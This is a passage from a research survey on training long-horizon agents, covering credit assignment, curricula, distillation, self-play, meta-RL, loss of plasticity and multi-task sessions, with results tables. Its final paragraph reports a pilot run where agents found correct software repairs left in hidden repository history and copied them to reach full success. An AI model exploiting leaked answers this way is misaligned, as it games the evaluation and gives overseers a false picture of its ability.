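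PPO avoids this problem by learning a value function. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used PPO for the same reason in *Turn-PPO*, after finding that GRPO had clear limitations on tasks with many turns. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, PPO trained more steadily than GRPO, whose rewards sometimes collapsed suddenly. But PPO improved slowly because its value function took time to become accurate.

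### Hindsight for language-model agents

Jiang and colleagues' own method, Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO), applies the hindsight idea to meanings instead of exact words. A small language model converts each state and action into a list of numbers, so that two differently worded requests for the same fact end up close together. HPO then looks for a scoring function v that makes

average v over steps from successful attempts − average v over all steps

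as large as possible. The score may not change by more than the distance between two steps, so similar actions get similar scores. An action scores well if it resembles what the agent did when it succeeded.

The final multiplier combines this step score S with GRPO's score E for the whole attempt, after HPO has put both on a similar scale:

(E + ωS) / (1 + ω),

where ω sets the weight of the step score. With ω = 1, a good search with S = 1.5 in a failed attempt with E = −1 gets a multiplier of +0.25. GRPO alone would have discouraged it.

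The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on questions that require web-style searches and on TextCraft, a text game about crafting items. One version of HPO took its successful examples from the current attempts, and the other used a fixed set that the model had produced before training.

| Model and task | PPO | GRPO | HPO, current successes | HPO, stored successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, search questions | 34.6% | 34.7% | 37.5% | 39.2% |
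| 7B, search questions | 40.5% | 39.5% | 44.1% | 43.9% |
| 3B, TextCraft | 76% | 81% | 84% | 86% |
| 7B, TextCraft | 89% | 87% | 93% | 93% |

HPO increased training time by only about 0.8%. When the researchers removed the score for the whole attempt, the smaller model still learned steadily and finished only slightly worse, so the step scores evidently carry useful information.

It is less clear whether HPO helps more as tasks get longer. The version with stored successes beat GRPO by about 4 to 5 percentage points both on questions that need several linked searches and on questions that need only one fact, though Jiang and colleagues emphasise the gains on the first kind. Even the questions that need several searches are short tasks compared with a game of Craftax.

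HPO might also make lock-in worse. The stored successes come from the model's original behaviour, so the steps of a new and better strategy could score poorly at first because they differ from those successes. The score for the whole attempt would still favour the new strategy, but whether it outweighs the step score depends on ω.

### From short problems to long ones

Better credit assignment doesn't help if every attempt fails. Graded training, or curriculum learning, starts with tasks the agent can already solve sometimes and makes them longer as it improves. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long tasks by chaining school mathematics problems. For example, the answer to a question about a babysitter's pay sets the price of a wallet in the next question, whose answer sets the length of a letter in a third. The model receives a reward only if the final answer is right.

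Qwen-2.5-3B was trained on single problems first, then on chains of two, three, four and five problems. The table compares this approach with three other ways of using the same amount of compute.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
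| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Graded, from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The paper reports gains of up to 2.9 times, and the figures in its table work out to 2.8 times for chains of four. Each training stage also prepared the model for the next. After training on chains of up to three, it solved 15.6% of chains of four, more than twice as many as before. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems.

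Motwani and colleagues explain the advantage with a simplified model. In the earlier task of 20 two-way choices, an agent that guesses succeeds only about once in a million attempts. If it instead learns each step to 96.6% accuracy before the next is added, it completes all the earlier steps at least half the time and regularly receives a reward for the new one. The experience needed then grows polynomially with the length of the task, rather than exponentially as in direct training. Rewarding each correct step separately would bring the same improvement.

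This account explains why training only on chains of five failed, but not why the random mix did. The mix contained plenty of single problems and pairs, which the model could often solve, yet training on it left the model worse at chains than no training. Something else must have gone wrong in that run, so it is a weak comparison.

Solving a chain of problems also takes more than being able to solve each one. If errors were independent, the untrained model would have solved 69% of pairs, but it solved only 35%. After graded training, the same calculation gives 47% for chains of five, while the model solved 9.8%. The model became better at carrying results from one problem to the next, but most of the shortfall remained.

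### Longer time limits

Many real tasks have no natural short version, but a designer can still stop the agent early and grade what it has done so far. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 106-billion-parameter model that reproduces the results of machine-learning papers. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate recordings of Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The recordings were too long for the model's context, so the researchers split each one into overlapping sections and repeated the task and the agent's reading of the paper at the start of every section. They then trained the model using reinforcement learning with time limits of two, four and six hours. Another language model graded the unfinished work against a detailed list of criteria.

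| Stage of training | Score on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| General supervised training | 38.6 |
| Imitation of the split recordings | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Four-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Six-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation provided 17.3 of the 24 points gained. It also raised the average number of turns from 115 to 733, so the model had learned to work for longer before reinforcement learning began. The model still scored below Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which reached 69.8.

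The last 6.7 points came from reinforcement learning, but they don't show that gradually increasing the time limit was necessary. Testing that would require an agent trained for equally long with a six-hour limit from the start. The improvement also carried over only weakly to other tasks, and each of the differences there could be due to chance. With reinforcement learning, the number of solved tasks rose from 304 to 314 out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, from 7 to 8 out of 48 on a set of hard terminal tasks, and from 15 to 23 out of 300 on a security benchmark.

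### When short practice does not carry over

In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, the small model trained on four-step workflows completed few with eight steps and none with 16. Its supervised training supplied the correct action at every step, so problems with exploration or credit assignment did not cause the failure.

Further tests in the same paper suggest that the number of steps was not the main obstacle either. The agent processes tables in these workflows, and each finished step adds another table to what it sees. When the researchers hid the contents of all tables except those needed for the next correct action, the same model completed all 20 eight-step workflows and 18 of 20 with 16 steps. Hiding the other contents also hints at what to do next, but that hint alone produced a smaller gain. Naming the relevant tables while leaving everything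 visible raised success on 16-step workflows from 0 to 7 out of 20, and hiding the other contents as well raised it to 19.

Longer input alone did not cause the problem. Adding eight irrelevant tables to the eight-step workflows made the input more than four times as long, but successes fell only from 8 to 7 out of 20. The model seems to have learned to choose actions in situations that looked a certain way, and longer tasks produced situations that looked different.

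Training on the longer workflows largely solved the problem, with success on 17 of 20 workflows at 16 steps. But long examples don't always help. In a separate test on simulated science experiments, a 27-billion-parameter model completed 46 of 90 runs after training only on short examples and 27 of 90 after training on a mixture of lengths. The mixture made it better at predicting the next recorded action (82% accuracy against 70%), which again shows that accuracy on single steps can be a poor guide to success on whole tasks.

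Practice on short tasks did help in *h1* and in Kim and colleagues' puzzles, where the longer tasks looked much like the shorter ones. So a curriculum should probably vary how tasks look as well as how long they last.

### Learning from a teacher

If an agent succeeds in 1% of attempts, 92% of GRPO's groups of eight attempts contain no success. These groups give GRPO no learning signal, because every return equals the group average.

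On-policy distillation instead gives the agent feedback on every word. The agent, called the student, attempts the task, and a stronger model, called the teacher, assigns probabilities to the possible next words at each point. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Unlike imitating recordings, this method lets the student learn from the situations its own actions lead to, including those that follow its mistakes.

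*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) compares distillation with GRPO in an artificial environment where the researchers controlled all of the model's earlier training. Additional training was unnecessary on some tasks, effective on others, and useless where the model lacked the foundation for the task. When tasks were long and the earlier training data were poor, distillation was effective over a wider range than GRPO because it pushed the model in a more consistent direction. The experiments also support graded training. Models that had learned only the individual skills could not combine them over long tasks, but adding a few long examples helped.

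When the teacher relied on procedures the student had never seen, distillation could also damage the student's existing understanding of the environment without fully teaching it the new procedures. *ECOD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit this harm by comparing how often the teacher and the student succeed at the same kind of task, and by giving direct guidance only on the student's failed attempts. The gain over standard distillation was modest, at most 4% in relative terms on unfamiliar household tasks.

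Distillation also requires a teacher that can already do the task. It works well for improving small models on long tasks, but by itself it leaves the strongest models without a teacher. *ATOD* (2026) combines distillation with GRPO and changes the balance between them during training, so that the student can also learn from the task's reward.

### OpenAI Five

The best-known early evidence for scaling up compute is OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each agent chose an action every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions per match. OpenAI trained the agents using PPO with a recurrent network, without a learned hierarchy or search. In April 2019, after ten months of training, they beat the reigning world champions in a version of the game with a limited choice of characters.

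In 2018, OpenAI reported raising its Dota 2 agent's discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. A reward then lost half its weight when it was about five minutes of play away, rather than 46 seconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that lengthening the horizon of an already strong agent beyond three minutes improved its results further, with diminishing returns.

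Even with a discount factor of 0.9997, a victory 20,000 steps away has only 0.25% of its full weight at the start of the match. The agents also received human-designed rewards for intermediate progress, such as collecting gold, killing opponents and destroying buildings. OpenAI Five therefore showed that an ordinary algorithm can learn very long games with the help of intermediate rewards.

### Craftax with 20 billion steps

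A recent result in Craftax, achieved with far less computing power, raises the same question. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained an agent from scratch for 20 billion steps, using PPO and an LSTM, the recurrent network from the memory experiments. The network had 14 million parameters. The agent reached a return of 162, 71% of the maximum. It made armour, learned to cast fireballs and fought its way down to level 6, the fire realm.

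Matthews and colleagues reported in 2024 that PPO reached 90% of the maximum reward in the simpler Craftax-Classic within a billion steps. In the full game, no method tested with the same number of steps reached any achievement in the two hardest classes, according to the Craftax project page.

In the new experiment, a plain recurrent policy learned to prepare for dangers that came much later, in a game whose episodes can last 100,000 steps. This weakens the case that agents need a built-in hierarchy for tasks of this length. The most obvious difference from the earlier experiments is the extra training, but the training runs were designed separately, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement it caused.

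Craftax also guides the agent with separate rewards for 67 achievements. Cornelisse ran an untrained agent for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps to see how many it would unlock by chance. The agent placed a stone in about 1% of episodes, entered the dungeon in 0.4%, and never unlocked 53 of the achievements. Learning to get the easy rewards brings an agent into situations where it can find harder ones by chance. With a reward only for defeating the final boss, the same agent would almost certainly have learned nothing.

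The final boss is on level 8, so the agent did not finish the game. The missing 29% of the return is worth about as much as eight of the hardest achievements. The agent needed the equivalent of more than 120 years of uninterrupted human play. One of the game's creators, who knew its rules in detail, first completed every achievement after about five hours.

More computation might close some of the remaining gap. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues found that agents sometimes stop improving because the samples PPO collects for each update become a poor guide to the real objective, rather than because of poor exploration or too small a network. Running up to a million copies of the environment at once let the agent keep improving long after an earlier method had stalled at five billion steps. Their comparison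 used a different benchmark, but it shows that a plateau is weak evidence that an agent needs a new architecture.

A direct test would be to train the same Craftax agent with fewer and fewer intermediate rewards and compare it with a hierarchical agent given the same number of steps. If the plain agent failed much sooner as rewards were removed, that would mean its success depends mainly on intermediate rewards.

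Language-model agents can sometimes manage without such rewards because they start with a lot of knowledge about the task. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four general-purpose agents the single goal of defeating the game's final boss, with no plan or assigned roles. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their players and won after 27 hours. They died 605 times but could continue because death in Minecraft, unlike in Craftax, doesn't end the game. They reached the boss's world after 13.5 hours and spent almost all the remaining time destroying the ten crystals that heal the boss. This was one run on the "Easy" setting, and it doesn't show how much of the agents' ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from training on text about a very popular game.

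## Can agents be trained to change strategy?

Training can teach agents to change strategy, but mostly for kinds of change they have practised. A person can make an agent switch by naming the better strategy, but only if that person already knows it. Researchers can train agents to switch without such help by using meta-reinforcement learning, varied opponents, learned switching rules, or long sessions of different tasks.

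### Using an early attempt to explore

An agent with only one attempt at a task may have little reason to explore, because it may never get to use what it finds out. Meta-reinforcement learning gives the agent several attempts and trains it to maximise the rewards from all of them. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, use an objective that can be written as

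J = E[G₀ + ΓG₁ + Γ²G₂ + … + Γᴺ⁻¹Gₙ₋₁], with n = N,

where N is the number of attempts, each G is the discounted return from one attempt, E is the average over tasks and random choices, and Γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later attempts count.

Suppose an agent has a familiar strategy that always earns 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones. One of the unfamiliar strategies always earns 1 and the other always earns 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it tries an unfamiliar strategy first, it can use the one that earns 1 from the second attempt on. The table shows the expected total over three attempts.

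| Weight Γ of later attempts | Always use the familiar strategy | Try an unfamiliar strategy first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.18 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 2.50 |

If Γ is above about 0.21, the agent should risk its first attempt on an unfamiliar strategy. It must remember the result to benefit from it, so its memory carries over between attempts even though the environment resets.

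### AdA and its successors

DeepMind applied this idea on a large scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its agent, AdA, acts in a simulated three-dimensional world where certain objects turn into others when they come together. The rules differ between tasks, and some are hidden from the agent. AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. It had one to six attempts at each task, and each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. An automatic curriculum favoured tasks at the edge of its ability.

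AdA's score improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks, without any change to its weights. In a task where combining the wrong objects led to a dead end, it tried different combinations, then repeated the one that worked and became faster at it. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores.

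The 1,000 new tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so they tested new combinations of familiar elements. One hand-designed task required the agent to use one object to move another, which was extremely rare in training. People could solve it, but AdA couldn't. The rules also stayed the same across all attempts at a task, so AdA practised finding a strategy that works, but not abandoning one that has stopped working.

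Training on so many tasks is slow. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) reports that a single AdA training run takes five weeks, and offers simpler grid worlds for research on the same problem.

Jiang and colleagues applied the approach to language models with a method called LaMer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, giving it up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Training rewards reflections that lead to a better next attempt. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method they tested. Both methods used the same number of attempts per update.

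| Task | GiGPO, first attempt | GiGPO, within three attempts | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shopping | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt in two of the three tasks, as expected, since it uses that attempt partly to explore. Two more attempts added 13 to 30 percentage points for LaMer but at most about 3 for GiGPO. LaMer did better still when it kept only its reflections and discarded the record of earlier attempts. The researchers suggest that reflections give more focused guidance.

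LaMer also did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on two kinds of household task that it had not trained on. It completed 81% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58%, and 50% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 36%. These tasks were closely related to the training tasks, which included heating an object and putting it somewhere. Training took about twice as long because the attempts at each task have to run one after another.

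*MAGE* (2026) trains a language model in a similar way against a pool of opponents. The agent plays several games in a row against the same opponent, and training uses the reward from the last one, so the agent can use the earlier games to study its opponent. The opponent's strategy stays fixed throughout the series, so the agent again practices identifying a situation rather than noticing that it has changed.

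### Why self-play can go in circles

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. Suppose the first version always plays rock in rock, paper, scissors. The second learns to beat it with paper, the third learns scissors, and the fourth goes back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the fourth is no better than the first.

Fictitious self-play trains each new version of an agent against an equal mixture of all earlier versions. In rock-paper-scissors, if the earlier versions played rock and paper, scissors averages 0 against them, with one win and one loss. Paper averages 0.5, with one win and one tie, so the next version plays paper again. Over many rounds, the mixture approaches one-third of each move, which no opponent can exploit.

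The strategy game StarCraft II poses the same problem on a much larger scale. Players gather resources, build armies and scout for hidden enemy units, and no single strategy beats all others. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepMind's agent AlphaStar trained in a league with three kinds of player:

- Main agents play against current and past members of the league, and more often against those that beat them.
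- Main exploiters play only against the current main agents and learn to exploit their weaknesses.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

Twelve agents trained for 44 days, and their saved versions added up to almost 900 players. In a smaller experiment, training by plain self-play produced a skill rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 from training against a mixture of current and past opponents. But the self-play agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. The self-play agent was forgetting how to beat old strategies, which could not be seen from the skill rating alone.

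AlphaStar began by imitating human games, and some agents in its league earned extra reward for following strategies taken from those games. It used human data because an agent that has mastered ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft, and is very unlikely to learn to use them well through random exploration. In the smaller experiments, removing all human data lowered the rating from 1,540 to 149.

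In October 2019, the final version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players. The main agents also improved against held-out opponents that followed particular human strategies. This is good evidence that they could handle new opponents, but not necessarily new kinds of strategy, because AlphaStar had learned from a large collection of human games. Its online opponents didn't know who they were playing. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games do not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

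### The loss to MaNa

An exhibition match in January 2019 showed some of that weakness. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that an earlier version had beaten the professional players TLO and MaNa 5–0 each. MaNa then beat a new prototype that had to move the game's camera to see different parts of the map.

According to The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision*, AlphaStar was marching a large army toward MaNa's base when MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar turned the whole army around to deal with them. MaNa withdrew the units, waited for the army to leave and sent them back. AlphaStar kept turning its army around, which gave MaNa time to build an army that could win. AlphaStar could have broken the pattern by leaving a few defenders at home.

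In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) suggests three possible causes: trouble with the camera, too little training, and flaws that had been there all along. He suspects the first two mattered most. The prototype had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December.

The match still shows that a strong agent can repeat a failing response many times within one game. AlphaStar had a recurrent memory, so it could in principle have recognised the repetition, but it had evidently not learned a suitable response in training. The earlier 10–0 record was also a poor test of flexibility. Korzekwa notes that the professionals faced 11 different agents in their 11 games, so they could never use what they learned about an agent in a second game against it.

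### Learning when to switch

A designer can also give an agent two modes of behaviour and let it learn when to switch between them. Pîslar and colleagues trained Atari agents that started exploring when their own predictions proved wrong, and compared them with agents that started exploring at regular intervals. Both explored 10% of the time, in bursts of ten steps. The prediction-based trigger concentrated the bursts in certain parts of an episode and led to clearly better learning, so the timing of exploration mattered as well as the total amount.

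These switches helped the agents learn, but the researchers measured performance with a policy that only pursued reward, on the same games it had trained on. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a trained agent could use the same signal to change strategy when the rules change.

In *Learning When to Switch*, Tava (2025) studied an agent that explores a maze in a spiral, then heads for the centre using a standard search algorithm. The agent uses Q-learning to choose how much of the maze to explore before switching, from 20% to 60%. It reconsiders this threshold every 50 steps, based on how much it has explored and how far it is from the centre. Tava planned to test six versions of the agent on ten mazes in each of four sizes, for a total of 240 configurations. The table shows average completion times for the main versions in the three maze sizes where every run finished.

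| Maze size | Never switches | Switches at 40% | Learned threshold | Time saved compared with 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 14.2 s | 12.8 s | 11.0 s | 14% |
| 32 × 32 | 60.0 s | 45.8 s | 39.6 s | 14% |
| 64 × 64 | 359.2 s | 226.6 s | 160.6 s | 29% |

The paper's headline improvement of 55% is for the learned threshold over never switching, in the largest of these mazes. A fixed threshold is a fairer comparison, but Tava tried only one. A fixed threshold of 20% or 30% might have done just as well, and so might a random choice among the five options. The reward also includes a bonus for switching at 30% to 50% and a penalty for switching much earlier or later, so the designer had already specified roughly when to switch.

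The agent makes only one kind of switch, from exploring to heading for the goal, and all the mazes have a similar structure. It adapts to walls it has not seen before, but the experiment does not include an unfamiliar kind of change or a strategy that stops working.

### Keeping the ability to learn

AdA, LaMer and AlphaStar do not update their weights after training. An agent that kept learning could, in principle, adapt to unforeseen changes. But neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity.

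One cause is that some of a network's units stop working. A common type of unit outputs max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of its inputs. If training pushes x below zero for every input the agent encounters, the unit always outputs 0. The gradient for its weights is then also 0, so further training on those inputs can't reactivate it. A network can lose many units this way while it learns one task and then have too few left to learn the next.

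Dohare and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two classes of images apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a very small share of the least-used units to new random weights. The connections from a reset unit to the next layer start at zero, so the reset barely affects what the network already does.

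Resetting units also helped a simulated walking robot cope with repeated changes in friction. It keeps the network able to learn, but it doesn't help the agent detect that its situation has changed or choose which strategy to try. The agent still needs a lot of new experience after each change.

Balloch more directly tested changes that were absent from training. One experiment compared eleven exploration methods in a maze where the key that opened the door changed after 5 million steps. NoisyNets, which explores by adding learned noise to a network's weights, adapted well, and it was also among the best methods when a simulated walking robot's thighs became longer. When lava became safe in another test, some methods found the new shortcut and others never did. Balloch measured adaptation speed only in runs that eventually learned both the old and the new task, so an unreliable method could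 look fast.

Balloch also built WorldCloner, an agent that learns explicit rules, such as what has to be true for a key to open a door. When an event contradicts a rule, WorldCloner revises its rules and retrains its policy in a simulation based on them. It did better than Dreamer with the safe lava and worse with the new key. When safe lava became harmful, the two adapted equally fast. An agent can recover from a change it never practised, but the best method depends on the change. These WorldCloner results are averages of three runs in small grid worlds.

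### Working without resets

A language-model agent often handles many tasks in one session, and its earlier work can help or mislead it later. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested this by joining existing benchmark tasks into long sessions. Each session had up to 20 personal-assistant tasks from GAIA2 or up to 40 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent's conversation and files carried over from one task to the next.

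Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well on average as in separate sessions, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points. All three did less work per task and reused what they had already written. In one session, an agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts and later reused it without checking for more. Across the three models, runs whose scripts had fixed limits like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

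A longer context window did not solve the problem. When the researchers raised the limit for software repairs from 200,000 to 1 million tokens, all three models did worse in long sessions. Froger and colleagues therefore trained an agent within such sessions, using a method they call Seq-RL. Each training example begins with a saved history of about 100,000 tokens, including earlier failures. The agent then works through six new tasks. The reward for each task except the last is

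Rᵢ = 0.85rᵢ + 0.15 × (average reward on the later tasks),

where rᵢ is the task's own reward. If an agent earns 1 on a task but leaves behind a faulty script that cuts its average reward on the later tasks to 0.5, Rᵢ is 0.925 instead of 1. This link to later tasks added only a small improvement.

The researchers trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, only on assistant tasks. They then tested it on software repairs, with a harness it had not used in training.

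| Additional training | Repairs completed, separate sessions | Repairs completed, long sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six-task sequences without a long history | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Seq-RL: six-task sequences after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Ordinary training on single tasks gave no benefit in long sessions, while Seq-RL raised the success rate by 16.4 points. Most of this gain came from practice with a long history, since training on single tasks after such a history did almost as well. Training on sequences mainly made the agent more efficient, as Seq-RL used 21% to 41% fewer output tokens than that version.

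Seq-RL also made the agent check its work more. In long sessions, it averaged 2.7 testing turns per repair, up from about 1.1 before this training. The habit carried over to a kind of work that the additional training didn't include. This is the strongest evidence of transfer among these methods, but the experiment covered only one model and measured success on a series of separate tasks rather than how often the agent replaced a failing strategy.

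An excluded pilot run gives a more direct example of agents changing strategy during a session. A setup error had left the correct repairs in the software's hidden history. The agents found them during the early tasks, began copying them, and reached a 100% success rate by the third task. They never did this in separate sessions, where each reset erased what they had found.
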